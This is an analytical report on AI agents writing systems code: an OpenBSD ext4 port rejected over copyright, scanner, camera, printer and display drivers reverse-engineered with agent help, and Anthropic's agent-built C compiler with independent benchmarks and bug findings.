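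The e2fsck result still has some value as evidence. De Grivel did not write the checker, and an implementation that miscounted free blocks or got the checksums wrong would probably have failed the check. On the scale used for the Wi-Fi driver, the result is third-level evidence, but only about the disk's structure after normal use.

A crash-consistency test has to interrupt the writing. The thorough method is to put a recorder between the file system and the disk. The recorder logs every write and every flush, a command that makes the disk finish the writes held in its cache. The tester creates, extends, renames and deletes files, then uses the log to rebuild the disk as a power cut could have left it at many moments.

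Between two flushes the disk may finish the writes in any order, so the tester has to try different combinations of finished writes. Three unfinished writes can leave the disk in eight states, the six in the table plus the two where all or none of the writes finished. Twenty can leave it in more than a million, so testers try a sample.

The tester mounts each rebuilt disk, lets any recovery code run, checks the structure with e2fsck and then compares the files with what should have survived. Programs call fsync to make sure a file is safely on the disk, and the function should return only when it is. If fsync returned for a database's payment record before the cut, the record must be there afterwards. Recovery code that resolved every inconsistency by deleting the files involved would pass e2fsck but fail this comparison.

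A rougher test is to kill a virtual machine while it is writing heavily, restart it and check the disk. This is weaker than a real power cut, which can make a disk lose writes that the host computer would normally keep when only the virtual machine is killed. Neither kind of test appears in De Grivel's log.

An agent-written disk driver from the same month had more outside testing. On 23 March, vegard (2026) wrote on the social network Mastodon that OpenAI's Codex had produced a Linux driver for qcow2, a format for virtual disks, in about a day of prompting. According to the post, the driver passed all of xfstests, a large suite of file system tests, with a variety of disk settings. The suite includes tests that simulate crashes, but it is mainly for Linux, so de Grivel could not simply have run it on OpenBSD.

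Passing such a suite once doesn't prove that the file system is correct either. In February 2026, *ext4: nojournal mode fixes* (Kara, 2026) repaired two faults in Linux's own no-journal mode. One had caused only occasional test failures until a change in timing made them much more common. The other prevented fsync from writing out inode metadata properly. Linux's ext4 code is mature and has expert maintainers, so a week-old implementation without a journal very likely has faults of this kind too.

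Users of FreeBSD's established ext2 code, which also handles ext4 disks, lost data too, but they could report the fault to a project with people to repair it. In a June comment on the bug report *files <4096 bytes are corrupted on ext4 filesystems*, Maste (2026) confirmed that all supported versions of FreeBSD now had the fix.

### Replaying a journal and writing one

In his log entry dated 16 and 18 March, de Grivel said his code could now replay a journal when mounting a disk, and could also clean up orphan inodes, which belong to files deleted while a program still had them open. After a crash, these files have no name but still take up space, as the Linux kernel documentation's *Orphan file* explains. De Grivel planned to publish a patch after another careful review.

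Replay is useful for a disk that moves between systems. If a Linux laptop loses power, its ext4 disk may contain complete transactions that Linux has not yet copied to their normal places. OpenBSD can apply them before it uses the disk. An implementation that can't replay them should refuse to write to the disk, because Linux may later replay the old transactions over the newer changes.

In *Ext4 read-only warning, Handbook*, Novais (2021) described a similar accident with FreeBSD. Novais edited files on a journaled ext4 partition meant for sharing with Linux, found them corrupted and had to repair the disk with fsck. The message shows why people who share disks between systems care about this problem, though it doesn't establish that the journal was responsible.

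Replay code has to skip some logged changes. For example, Linux may log a change to a directory block, then delete the directory and reuse the block for a photo. Replaying the old change would overwrite part of the photo with directory data. ext4 prevents this with revocation records, which list blocks that replay must skip. Replay code that ignored them could pass a simple demo and still damage files.

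Replaying Linux's journal does not protect changes that OpenBSD makes. If OpenBSD loses power in the middle of an append that it never wrote to the journal, the next mount has nothing to replay. To write a journal, the file system has to group all the changes that belong to one operation, wait until the commit block is on the disk before writing them to their normal locations, add revocation records when it reuses blocks, and free space in the journal when it fills up.

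Writing a journal affects every function that creates, extends, renames or deletes a file. The Haiku Project's *Ext3 Journal Implementation*, which describes the same job for another small operating system, explains that most operations consist of many smaller ones, which a transaction has to group so that they behave as one. Replay is easier to add because it runs once, at mount, and can be largely separate from the rest of the code. De Grivel said that he had replay, but there is no mention in his log of writing a journal.

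### Why OpenBSD refused the code

OpenBSD's developers refused the code because of its copyright status. De Grivel posted the files with copyright notices but no mention of how he had made them. On his blog, however, he had called the work "pure AI" combined with his own reviews and testing.

Some people on the mailing list worried that the code was a disguised copy of Linux's. Linux uses the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it under the same terms, and OpenBSD avoids adding such code. Keeping the agents away from Linux's files did not remove this worry. Corbet points out that the models had almost certainly trained on them. Christian Schulte argued that even an implementation from scratch would need knowledge from GPL-licensed documents.

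Theo de Raadt, who leads OpenBSD, disagreed with Schulte. He said copyright law allows people to reimplement structures and algorithms, which is how different systems work together. He objected instead that OpenBSD needs permission to combine and redistribute every piece of code it includes, and only a copyright holder can give it. Lawyers and the software community did not accept that a person who merely directs an AI holds copyright in the output, and the law does not recognise the AI or its maker as the holder. De Raadt therefore believed that nobody could give OpenBSD that permission.

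Damien Miller, another OpenBSD developer, put more weight on the uncertainty about who owns the code. The owner might be the company that runs the model, the programmers who wrote Linux's ext4 code, everyone whose work was in the training data, or somebody else. Miller wrote that "the law hasn't caught up to the technology yet" and that OpenBSD couldn't risk a later ruling against it.

If AI-written code has no owner, OpenBSD needs no permission to use it, which would answer de Raadt's argument. It wouldn't answer Miller's, because a court might find an owner. A participant in the FreeBSD forum thread *Who owns the code Claude wrote?* objected to de Raadt's argument on the grounds that a person may own such code. A photographer can own a portrait that a camera produced, so a person's creative input may also be enough when the tool is an AI. The same participant advised programmers to keep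 their prompts as evidence, and warned that models sometimes reproduce long pieces of their training data nearly word for word. De Grivel had worked on the project for months and made many of the decisions, so he might have had a case for ownership, but OpenBSD had little reason to take on the dispute for one file system.

De Grivel refused on the list to withdraw his copyright claims, and told the developers it was "totally crazy the amount of code you can steal in just 1h". De Raadt said the chance of accepting new code with such a doubtful copyright was zero.

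On 23 March, de Grivel wrote that the developers' view seemed far-fetched to him but entirely possible, and that he would remove all the AI-generated code and keep only his own. That would leave very little if the driver was as purely AI-written as he had said. His log has no later entry.

The code did its main task on de Grivel's machine, and the objections that Corbet reports from de Raadt and Miller concern ownership, not speed or crashes, so this case isn't an example of AI-written code that failed. The copyright objection settled the matter before the code had to pass a technical review, but copyright wasn't the only obstacle. A reviewer would probably have asked about the journal, and Corbet doubts that anyone could maintain such code if its nominal author doesn't understand it.

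Other projects differ on whether to accept AI-generated code. According to heise online, NetBSD has treated it as "tainted" since May 2024, and in 2025 FreeBSD's core team leaned against using AI to generate code because of licence concerns. *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Debian, a Linux distribution, decided in August 2026 to allow AI-assisted contributions. Linux itself also accepts them, under rules that a later section covers. *Humane post-AI policy for live coding software development* (McLean, 2026), published in October, sets out a ban by Strudel, a music programming project. One of its reasons, close to de Raadt's, is that in many countries AI-generated work has no copyright holder, so nobody can license it.

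OpenBSD may not have applied its own rule consistently. OSNews' *openbsd and slopcode raindrop to a torrent*, written before the release of OpenBSD 7.9, reports that the project had merged AI-generated code for tmux, a terminal program, into its base system. Users had been asking for about six weeks whether this was acceptable, and the lead developers had not answered.

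## Scanner, camera, printer and display drivers tested against real hardware

The agents in the FreeBSD and OpenBSD projects could read source code that did a similar job. For many scanners, cameras and printers, the only working driver is closed-source, usually for Windows, and the maker publishes no manual for the chip. An agent writing a driver for one of these must work out how to communicate with the device by observing it.

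### A film scanner with a new chip

Christian Schaller, a director of software engineering at the Linux company Red Hat, bought a Plustek OpticFilm 8200i scanner to digitise old family negatives. He chose that model because Linux supported it, but Plustek had changed the chip without changing the name, as he explains in *Using Artificial Intelligence to reverse engineer hardware* (2026). SANE, the standard collection of Linux scanner drivers, supported the older version's Genesys GL845 chip but not the GL128 in his scanner.

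Schaller asked Claude Code to write a driver, made no progress, and gave up for a few months. Then he saw a post on X by Tom Crider, a developer known as GloriousEggroll, who had repaired a mouse driver by giving an agent full control of a Windows installation. Schaller pasted the post into Claude and asked for help doing the same for his scanner. Within a few hours he had his first scan under Linux, which was flawed but clearly showed the picture on the negative. Some days later he had a driver he considered nearly perfect. Crider's post dates from 26 September 2026, according to its ID number, which X bases on the time of posting. Schaller published his account on 15 October, so the second attempt took less than three weeks.

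SANE's drivers run inside the scanning program, outside the kernel, so the agent can usually retry immediately after a crash. In that respect, the scanner was an easier job than the Wi-Fi card.

Schaller thinks that recording scans run in Windows "worked wonders", probably together with improvements to Claude Code. He gives no version numbers and didn't try the newer Claude Code without the Windows machine, so it's unclear how much each contributed. The recordings are a plausible cause, because in the radio-tag experiment by Shah and colleagues, the same models completed more tasks when they had instruments and other help.

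### Comparing two recordings

A computer controls a USB scanner by sending it requests, some to set or read the scanner's registers and others to fetch the image. A trace is a recording of these requests. One made while the vendor's driver is scanning contains a sequence known to produce a scan, but doesn't show why those requests are needed.

Schaller afterwards had Claude turn his scripts into a general tool, hw-harness, which other people can use with Claude or Codex. It follows four steps:

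1. Windows runs in a virtual machine on a Linux computer. Linux hands the real scanner over to it, and the vendor's driver makes a scan.
2. Linux records the USB traffic from outside the virtual machine with usbmon, a tool built into its kernel. Windows can't see the recorder.
3. The new driver makes the same scan directly from Linux, and usbmon records that too.
4. The agent compares the two traces and treats each difference as a possible bug.

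In an invented example, the agent has the Windows driver scan the same negative at three resolutions, with all other settings unchanged. Apart from the image data, the traces differ only in one byte, which the driver writes to one register just before each scan.

| Resolution (dots per inch) | Byte in the trace (hexadecimal) | Same value in decimal |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 18 | 24 |
| 600 | 0C | 12 |
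| 1,200 | 06 | 6 |

The resolution multiplied by the byte is always 7,200. The agent guesses that the byte sets how far the motor moves between lines of the image, in units of 1/7,200 inch. If so, the byte should be 3 at 2,400 dots per inch, and one more recording can confirm it.

If the agent's own driver sends 18 every time, its scans at 300 dots per inch look right. At 600, the motor moves twice as far as it should between lines, so the picture comes out at half its proper height. The picture alone would show that something was wrong, but the comparison also shows the agent exactly which byte to fix.

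Programmers worked this way long before coding agents. *Red Hat Engineering Director Uses AI to Tackle Linux's Undocumented Driver Problem* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) describes tools from 2004 that recorded USB requests, which developers then filtered with their own scripts. In a 2013 thread on SANE's mailing list, *Pulstek OpticBook 3800*, a developer explained that even a datasheet for the chip wasn't enough, because the motors and some other parts vary between scanner models. The developer said that full support required running an experimental driver and comparing its debugging output with a USB log.

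Schaller estimates that this work often took weeks of patient effort. An agent can read thousands of lines of a trace, notice that a sequence repeats with one byte changed, propose a meaning for the byte and write a test. The trace is easier to interpret with a record of what the user was doing at each moment. *Reverse Engineer That USB Device In Style* (Williams, 2026) describes usb-rea, a tool by Emir Mrkaljević that lets people add notes about their actions while they record. An agent that operates Windows itself can add these notes without help because it knows which button it clicked and when.

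### Where trace comparison can mislead

Some differences between the traces are harmless. The vendor's driver might check 40 times whether the lamp has warmed up, and the new driver 38 times. Recording the vendor's driver twice with the same settings would show the agent which parts of a trace vary from one run to the next.

A driver can also have a bug even when its traces match. Before a scan, a driver may measure the light from the lamp and calculate corrections from it. A new driver could skip the measurement and always send the corrections from the recording. The traces would match and the scans would look fine on the developer's scanner, but a different scanner, or the same one with an older lamp, would get the wrong exposure. There is no sign that Schaller's driver does this. He says every constant in the new driver comes from a recording, and presents this as a strength of the method.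 That makes the constants easier to check, but it doesn't show that they suit other scanners.

The largest gap is the events that nobody thinks to record. If nobody cancels a scan or unplugs the scanner while Windows is running it, the traces won't show how a driver should respond, and a driver with no code for these events would still match the vendor's trace perfectly.

The method reduces one worry raised about the ext4 code, that an agent might copy somebody else's work. According to Vaughan-Nichols, hw-harness deliberately leaves the vendor's executable driver files alone. The method does not resolve Theo de Raadt's objection that the agent's code may have no copyright holder.

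### What the scanner driver can do

According to Schaller's list, the driver scans in colour, grey, infrared, or colour and infrared together. It covers resolutions from 300 to 7,200 dots per inch at 8 or 16 bits per channel, and it can raise the exposure for dense negatives. It also uses the infrared image to remove dust and scratches. Infrared light passes through the dyes in colour film but not through dust, so the infrared image shows where the dirt is. The silver in traditional black-and-white film also blocks infrared, so the feature can mistake parts of the picture for dirt on those negatives, a problem that a demo with a colour negative would not reveal.

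When the driver was nearly done, Schaller discovered that somebody else had added support for the scanner to SANE while his own project lay idle. This made his driver less necessary but gave him something to compare it with, and he published the two drivers' scans of the same negative side by side. Two drivers with separate authors are unlikely to share a mistake, so agreement between them would be good evidence that both are correct. But scans of one negative can mostly show differences in things like colour and sharpness, not which driver still works after a hundred scans. The comparison also wasn't independent, because Schaller had produced one of the drivers.

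Schaller tested the driver mostly with Negative Vibes, a scanning program he also built with Claude. SANE's common interface is supposed to let any scanning program use any scanner. If Claude misunderstood part of that interface, the driver and the program may share the mistake and still work together. Another program might expose the mistake by requesting settings in a different order or stopping a scan halfway. Schaller also has the driver's Fedora package rebuilt automatically after every change, which checks that the code still compiles but doesn't test scanning.

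Such testing can miss faults like those found in related scanners. One owner of an OpticFilm 7400 had scanning "basically working" with SANE, according to the bug report *[Genesys] Plustek OpticFilm 7400 v1 bugs*, but every grey scan came out corrupt, colour scans were corrupt only if saved as JPEG, and the scanner's two buttons did nothing. SANE's developers have since merged fixes for the corrupt files. Every feature worked on the OpticFilm 7300 and 7500i, but the scanners locked up so often that the developers did not mark them as fully supported, according to the code submission *genesys*.

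Lock-ups matter more for long scans. A 35 mm frame scanned at 300 dots per inch in 8-bit colour produces about 360 kilobytes of image data. At 7,200 dots per inch, with 16 bits per channel and an infrared channel, it produces about 550 megabytes, roughly 1,500 times as much. A driver could complete the small scan repeatedly and still fail partway through the large one.

Incomplete drivers were common before agents wrote any. The SANE Project's *sane backends* page lists 1,811 supported scanners and grades the support as complete for 826, good for 831, basic for 130 and minimal for 24. Schaller's feature list would compare well with those of many of these drivers. But his evidence reaches the second of the four levels, at which a driver runs its main path on a stated device. He has used his driver on one scanner, apparently in several modes, and there are no reports yet of other people using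 it for weeks.

### A laptop camera with no bus to record

Schaller then told Claude to reuse the scripts on the camera in his laptop, a Lenovo ThinkPad X1 Carbon Gen 14. A Linux driver for its Sony IMX471 sensor already existed, but the pictures were dark, especially towards the edges, and had a yellow-green cast. He started in the morning and by the end of the day had patches for the kernel driver and for libcamera, the software that turns the sensor's raw output into a normal picture.

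The scanner method would not work here because the sensor sends its pixels to an image processor in the Intel chip over an internal link called MIPI, which usbmon can't record. For devices like this, hw-harness collects what Windows stores about the hardware: the driver's installation files, entries in the registry (Windows' settings database), device properties, and the ACPI tables in which the laptop's firmware describes its parts. These may contain useful settings, but they don't record what a working driver does, so the agent had no second trace to match. It probably relied mainly on the picture itself for feedback.

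Vaughan-Nichols lists five faults that the patches addressed:

- The driver handled cropping (the choice of which part of the sensor to use) incorrectly.
- It defined a register for test patterns with the wrong size.
- It set too low a limit on analogue gain, the amplification of the sensor's signal.
- Nothing corrected for lens shading, the natural darkening towards the edges of a picture.
- The white-balance calculation mixed numbers from incompatible scales.

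A mix of scales could tint a picture, as in this example with made-up numbers. A sensor reports a small value even in total darkness, called the black level, which the software has to subtract first. Suppose the black level is 64 on the sensor's 10-bit scale, and a grey wall gives 464 for green and 264 for red. Subtracting 64 leaves 400 and 200, so the software should double the red. On an 8-bit scale the same black level is 16. If the software subtracts 16 from the 10-bit values when it calculates the correction, it gets 448 and 248, and multiplies the red by only 1.8. If it then applies that correction to the properly subtracted values, red ends up about 10% too weak and the wall looks slightly green.

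#### Why the gain limit may have been low

The low gain limit may have been deliberate. In June 2026, the driver's developer reduced the maximum setting to 800 to lessen flickering, according to Hsuan, in *[PATCH v4 0/3] Add Sony IMX471 camera sensor driver*. It is unclear from that number alone how much amplification it allows. When a contributor tried to add the sensor to libcamera, a reviewer asked where one of the constants came from. Cronin (2026), in *[v2] libipa*, replied that the kernel driver gave no formula for the gain. The follow-up, Cronin (2026), in *[v4,1/2] libipa*, contains measurements from a real laptop with the same sensor. They fit this formula to within about 1.5%:

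gain = 1024 / (1024 − setting)

A setting of 800 therefore amplifies the signal about 4.6 times. Some other Sony sensors that follow the formula go up to 960, which gives 16 times. If the IMX471 can also go up to 960, the cap of 800 limits it to less than a third of its possible amplification, which could explain dark pictures in a dim room.

Raising the limit might also bring the flicker back. Before-and-after photographs can't show flicker, so someone would have to record video, preferably under the kind of lighting that caused the problem before. An agent that reads only the code would see an oddly low limit but not the reason for it, which is in the developer's message to the mailing list.

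#### "Working" and looking right

Three months before Schaller published his account, Petheram (2026) tested the driver on the same laptop model and reported that the camera worked at 1280 by 720 pixels. The two accounts can both be true, because Petheram confirmed to the kernel mailing list that images arrived from the sensor but didn't discuss their colour or brightness.

The driver had at least one more fault that affected exposure, beyond the five that Vaughan-Nichols lists. According to Carlier, in *[PATCH] media*, it passed along an error variable without first setting it to zero. If the variable held any other value, the driver silently skipped the exposure setting. This could happen whenever the camera started, depending on what was left in memory, so the fault might not show up in a whole day's testing.

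Schaller's evidence for the improvement is pictures taken before and after the fixes. In the caption, he writes that the colours are better than they look because the room was fairly dark by the end of the session. The pictures are therefore weak evidence about colour, although they could still show a large improvement. Photographing a printed colour chart under the same lamp each time would have given the agent numbers to compare.

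By 19 October Schaller had submitted the kernel patches to Linux, and another developer, Wim Taymans, was reviewing the libcamera changes. That review also matters to owners of other laptops, because Schaller said the white-balance fix applies to other sensors with 10-bit or 12-bit raw output. A mistake in it could spoil pictures on cameras he has never tried.

Agents have an easier time when they can read the vendor's code. *Experimental Linux support for the Fairphone 6 wide camera* (nondescriptpointer, 2026) describes getting a phone camera working with heavy help from a language model, partly by comparing the vendor's published register definitions with an existing Linux driver.

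### A printer driver for macOS

Kuber Mehta, a developer in India, wanted to use an HP Laser 1008a with a Mac. HP had released only Windows and Linux drivers for this 2023 printer. In August 2026, TechRadar's *No driver, no problem* reported that Mehta had produced a macOS driver in 30 to 40 prompts, using Claude Code with the Opus 4.8 model.

The printer is a rebadged Samsung that accepts neither PostScript nor PCL, the two common printer languages. The computer has to turn each page into a grid of dots and encode it in a Samsung format called SPL3. The driver therefore mostly converts files, and it has no interrupts to handle and no memory to share with the device.

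Mehta and the agent identified the format by studying the printer's error pages. They then ran HP's Linux converter in a container (an isolated Linux environment) on the Mac, which produced genuine SPL3 data. That data is a very good reference because a developer can run the same page through the old and new converters and compare the files without printing anything. TechRadar doesn't say whether Mehta did this. Its headline calls the printer "Windows-only", which obscures how much the Linux driver helped.

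The published installer patches SpliX, an open-source driver package that already supported two related Samsung formats. The agent added a third format and made the package work with this printer, a much smaller task than writing a printer driver from scratch. A later revision replaced the Python code and USB libraries with a small native helper program.

Mehta had to correct several false claims by the agent. TechRadar doesn't list them, so it is hard to tell how much skill the corrections took. Mehta was already a developer, though new to macOS drivers. Someone with no technical background might have accepted a wrong answer and got stuck.

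The code is public, so other owners can try it. The article does not report any tests of paper jams, unusual paper sizes or the related 1003 and 1006 models.

### A webcam and a mirror

A printed page or a scan shows the user the end result, but a screenshot only copies the picture in the computer's memory. The graphics hardware still has to read that picture and send it to the panel with correctly timed signals. If the driver gets this wrong, the screenshot can look perfect while the screen flickers, shows the wrong colours or stays black.

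A camera pointed at the screen can give an agent the missing feedback. Udinmwen (September 2026) reported in *An AI agent now checks its own driver code* that Justin Schroeder had done this with an older Intel MacBook while an agent rewrote code for its AMD Radeon graphics driver. A laptop's webcam faces away from its screen, so Schroeder used a mirror to let the agent see the result of each change.

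People had used cameras this way to understand hardware before. In *Reverse engeneering of a network attached scanner?*, Knochen (2014) shared a recording of a scanner's network traffic and a synchronized webcam video. Other developers could see, for example, where in the traffic the scanner's spindle started to turn.

A webcam can miss faults in a display. Most webcams take about 30 pictures a second, while a typical laptop screen refreshes 60 times a second, so a brief flicker can fall between two pictures. Webcams also adjust their own brightness and colour, which can hide a dim or tinted screen. A second computer with its own camera would not need the mirror, and the agent could keep running there if the new driver crashed the laptop.

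The MacBook experiment is still only anecdotal evidence from one machine. There seems to be no published test showing which faults the agent found through the camera, or whether the driver afterwards worked with sleep or an external monitor. A simple test of the idea would be to add faults that don't appear in screenshots, such as a wrong refresh rate or swapped colours at the panel, and count how many the agent detects.

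## A C compiler that builds the Linux kernel

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. An agent writing one can test it within seconds, without a mirror or webcam, by compiling a program, running it and comparing the output with the right answer. Programmers have spent decades collecting C test programs with known answers. For any program outside those collections, GCC, the usual compiler on Linux, can provide the expected output.

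In February 2026, Anthropic released a C compiler written by Claude Opus 4.6 that could build the Linux kernel. The company published the source code with its full history. Outsiders could test the compiler without buying a particular laptop or scanner, and several did within weeks. As a result, it is one of the most closely checked pieces of agent-written systems code.

### Sixteen agents and one repository

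Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran the project and described it on 5 February, according to Willison (2026) in *The Claude C Compiler* for the date. According to Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents worked at the same time, each in its own container, with none in charge. A short script started a new session whenever one ended. The agents shared their code through Git, which records every change. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file with the task's name. If two agents claimed the same task, Git made the second choose another.

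The agents ran for two weeks without internet access and used nearly 2,000 sessions. They wrote 100,000 lines of Rust code for just under $20,000, or about $10 a session.

Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the feedback the agents got from them. The test program printed only a few lines, because a model can process only a limited amount of text. It also had a quick mode that ran 1% or 10% of the tests, since the agents would otherwise spend hours on testing. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks to stop that.

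It is hard to say how much compiler expertise Carlini supplied. Derek Jones, who has written several commercial compilers, suspects in *An LLM generated C compiler* (2026) that the unpublished prompts contain many detailed instructions from an expert. Carlini says he specified some parts of the design but not how to build them. Waldek Hebisch (2026), replying to Jones on the newsgroup comp.compilers, pointed out that Carlini had already tried the task with earlier Claude models, so his prompts probably drew on that experience. The tests may have drawn on it too, and an agent can learn a great deal about what to build next from a well-chosen test.

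### Using GCC to find the faulty file

The agents could no longer divide the work effectively when they reached the Linux kernel. With hundreds of small tests, each agent could fix a different failure. But the kernel is one huge program, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini's solution was to compile most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. The two compilers' output can be combined because C compilers for the same kind of computer follow shared rules about how functions pass values and how data is arranged in memory. If the mixed kernel worked, the selected files were probably fine. If it didn't, the agent switched some of them back to GCC and tried again.

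Suppose the new compiler compiles 256 files, one of them wrongly, and the kernel fails to start. The agent gives 128 of the files back to GCC. If the kernel now starts, the bad file is among those 128; if not, it is among the other 128. Halving the group each time finds the file in eight rounds. Another agent with a different random selection will probably find a different bug, so all 16 agents can work at once.

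Some files worked separately but failed together, so the agents had to search for the pairs that failed. Carlini gives no example, but one possible cause is running out of stack, the memory that holds a function's variables while it runs. The kernel gives each task a small, fixed amount of it. If the new compiler's functions use too much stack, one function may fit by itself but run out of space when it calls another.

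The method only finds bugs that stop the test kernel from working. If the new compiler mistranslates an error handler that never runs during the test, the test can't distinguish its output from GCC's.

### What GCC still had to do

Carlini reported that the compiler could build a bootable Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It could also build large programs such as the database PostgreSQL and the video software FFmpeg, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests. That counts as third-level evidence, because the agents did not write those suites. But the agents could practise on these tests, which other people had developed over years, so a high score is weaker evidence of how the compiler handles other programs than a high score on hidden tests would be.

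He also published a list of faults in the compiler. It could not build every project, and the code it produced ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations off. He tried hard to fix several of these problems, but the fixes often broke something else.

The compiler also relied on GCC for assembling and linking. C compilers usually produce assembly language, a text form of machine instructions. An assembler converts this into object files, which a linker joins. Claude had started writing its own assembler and linker, but they were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for the demo video.

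On x86, the new compiler also used GCC to compile the part of the kernel that runs first. A PC that starts in the traditional way begins in real mode, a 16-bit mode that dates from 1978. The kernel includes a small setup program for this mode, which collects facts such as the amount of memory and then switches the processor to a modern mode. Linux limits this program's code to 32 KB.

A processor in real mode defaults to 16-bit numbers and addresses. A compiler can still use 32-bit instructions if it puts the byte 66 in front of them for a 32-bit number and 67 for a 32-bit address. For example, an instruction that loads a variable from the stack takes three bytes in 32-bit mode (8B 45 F8) and five in real mode (67 66 8B 45 F8). The new compiler could do this correctly, but the resulting code was over 60 KB.

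GCC uses the same prefixes in its own 16-bit mode, and its version fits, so the prefixes can't be the main problem. Carlini's compiler produces too many instructions. Elsewhere that only makes a program bigger and slower, but here the kernel could not start without GCC's help. ARM and RISC-V computers have no 16-bit stage, so the compiler could handle all of their C code.

### A kernel that compiled but did not link

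Three days after Carlini's post, *CCC vs GCC* (2026) reported an attempt to build Linux 6.9 for x86 with Claude's C Compiler (CCC) and with GCC, on two identical virtual machines. For the CCC build, the tester used GCC for the 16-bit code and the kernel's assembly files. CCC compiled all 2,844 C files without an error, but the linker then stopped with 40,784 errors and produced no kernel.

The errors came from relocations, which are entries in an object file that mark where the linker must fill in an address. Some belonged to a table that the kernel uses to switch features such as tracing on and off, and others to the table of kernel functions that loadable modules, including most device drivers, can call.

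This result seems to contradict Carlini's, but the two tests probably used different assemblers. Carlini used GCC's in his demo. The tester built CCC to use GCC only for 16-bit code, and by default that build uses CCC's own assembler to write the object files for C code, including the relocations. If so, the test found a fault in CCC's assembler and is weak evidence about Carlini's setup. Repeating the test with the option to use GCC's assembler would show whether the assembler explains the difference.

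Zero compile errors is also a weaker result than it sounds, because CCC rarely rejects code. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler* reports that GCC rejected some code with incompatible types, while CCC compiled it.

### Slowdowns from zero to 158,000-fold

Several people measured how fast programs compiled with CCC ran, and their results varied widely. In this table, 1 means the program ran as fast as the version compiled with GCC, and higher numbers mean it ran slower. GCC's -O0 setting turns off nearly all optimisation, and -O2 is a normal setting for released software.

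| Program | GCC setting | CCC's running time relative to GCC's |
|---|---|---|
| Turing machine simulator | -O0 | 0.9 |
| Turing machine simulator | -O2 | 2.76 |
| Small test with 32 variables | -O0 | 4.2 |
| Small test with 32 variables | -O2 | 41.6 |
| SQLite, inserting 100,000 rows | -O0 | 1.7 |
| SQLite, slowest query | -O0 | 158,129 |

Most of the ordinary slowdown comes from how CCC uses the processor's registers. These are a few very fast storage cells, separate from the device registers a driver writes to. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* compares the code for a function that adds two integers. At its highest setting, GCC uses one instruction to add them and one to return. CCC copies both numbers from registers to memory, then reads them back before adding.

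Modern processors can offset much of this waste. In *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, Gnanasekaran tested a program that simulates about 47 million steps of a Turing machine, a very simple theoretical computer. CCC's version needed 3.3 times as many instructions as GCC's at -O2, but took only 2.76 times as long because the instructions were simple and the processor completed more of them per cycle. It was 12% faster than GCC's version at -O0, an exception to Carlini's statement that CCC's output was slower than unoptimised GCC code.

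The penalty also depends on the processor. In a loop that mostly reads from memory, Chips and Cheese measured two extra cycles per read on recent AMD and Intel cores but six or seven on recent Arm ones. The AMD and Intel cores are better at passing a value directly from the instruction that stores it to the next one that loads it.

Chips and Cheese also ran the eight C-only programs in SPEC CPU2017, a standard speed test. The article is a spoof written as revolutionary propaganda, but its measurements are detailed. Compiling with CCC instead of GCC reduced the programs' speed by more than 70% on average, so they would take over three times as long. The smallest reduction was just under 35%. One of the eight programs is a version of GCC itself. When compiled with CCC, it crashed every time on the Arm processor but finished some runs on AMD and Intel.

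A function with many variables slows down more, because a good compiler can keep the most frequently used ones in registers while CCC keeps moving them all to and from memory. SQLite, a widely used database, does much of its work in a single function with over 100 variables. But this explains only a small part of a 158,000-fold slowdown.

#### The query that took two hours

The SQLite benchmark in *CCC vs GCC* has 42 operations. GCC's version finished them in 10.3 seconds at -O0 and CCC's in 2 hours and 6 minutes, about 737 times as long. One query, number 18, accounts for about 98% of CCC's time:

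| Operation | GCC -O0 (seconds) | CCC (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 18: rows whose value is not in a second table | 0.047 | 7,432 |
| 38: join two tables and group the result | 0.002 | 52.5 |
| 19: rows whose value is in the second table | 0.020 | 15.5 |
| 3: group and sort | 1.218 | 8.39 |
| 42: delete a table | 0.051 | 0.057 |

The other 41 operations together took CCC's version between one and a half and three minutes, compared with about 10 seconds for GCC's. CCC's version was therefore roughly 9 to 18 times slower on these operations, far less than 737 times.

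Query 18 contains the condition `WHERE a NOT IN (SELECT a FROM test2)`. For each of 100,000 rows in one table, it checks whether the row's value is missing from a second table of 10,000 rows. *CCC vs GCC* assumes that SQLite compares every row in the first table with every row in the second, which takes about a billion steps. The trips to memory make each step roughly four times slower, and the larger program makes it another two to three times slower because it doesn't fit in the processor's cache. According to the article, this adds up to a 158,000-fold slowdown over a billion steps.

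The arithmetic doesn't work. If every step takes 12 times as long, a billion steps also take 12 times as long. GCC's version also can't have done a billion steps in the 0.047 seconds it ran, because that would be over 20 billion steps a second.

SQLite has a much quicker method for such queries. It normally puts the second table's values into a temporary b-tree, a sorted structure that is fast to search, and looks up each row there (Dan Kennedy, SQLite User Forum, 2022). Medcalf, in *Operation speed* (2021), contrasts this with rescanning the whole second table for every row. GCC's time easily fits the quick method, which would have needed only 100,000 lookups.

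CCC's version may have scanned the second table for every row, or rebuilt the temporary b-tree each time. Either would mean about 10,000 times as much work. That leaves a factor of 16, not far above the 8 to 12 that *CCC vs GCC* attributes to slow code. A small arithmetic mistake in the compiled SQLite could make it choose the wrong method. The benchmark's correctness checks would miss the mistake, because both methods return the same rows. This is only a guess, but SQLite's EXPLAIN command prints the steps it plans to take, so anyone with both versions could check.

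### Wrong arithmetic in random programs

CCC did make arithmetic mistakes of this sort. In tests reported in a GitHub discussion, it mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. Both tools write random C programs to catch compilers producing wrong results. Regehr (2026), whose research group made both tools, decided to find out how extensive the problems were.

YARPGen can predict what each of its programs should print, but Csmith can't, so with Csmith the tester compiles each program in two ways, such as with CCC and with GCC, and compares the output. In either case the tester then has to shrink the failing program to a few lines, because a compiler bug is almost impossible to trace from a long random program.

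One of Regehr's shortened programs divides 3,357,492,005 by 3. The number fits in 32 bits only if the compiler treats it as unsigned, meaning never negative. If the compiler treats it as signed, the same bits represent −937,475,291 and the division gives a wrong answer. Several of CCC's bugs involved confusing signed and unsigned numbers. In one case, CCC treated many unsigned 32-bit values as if they would fit in a signed 32-bit number, so it used a fast division method that was invalid for the large ones.

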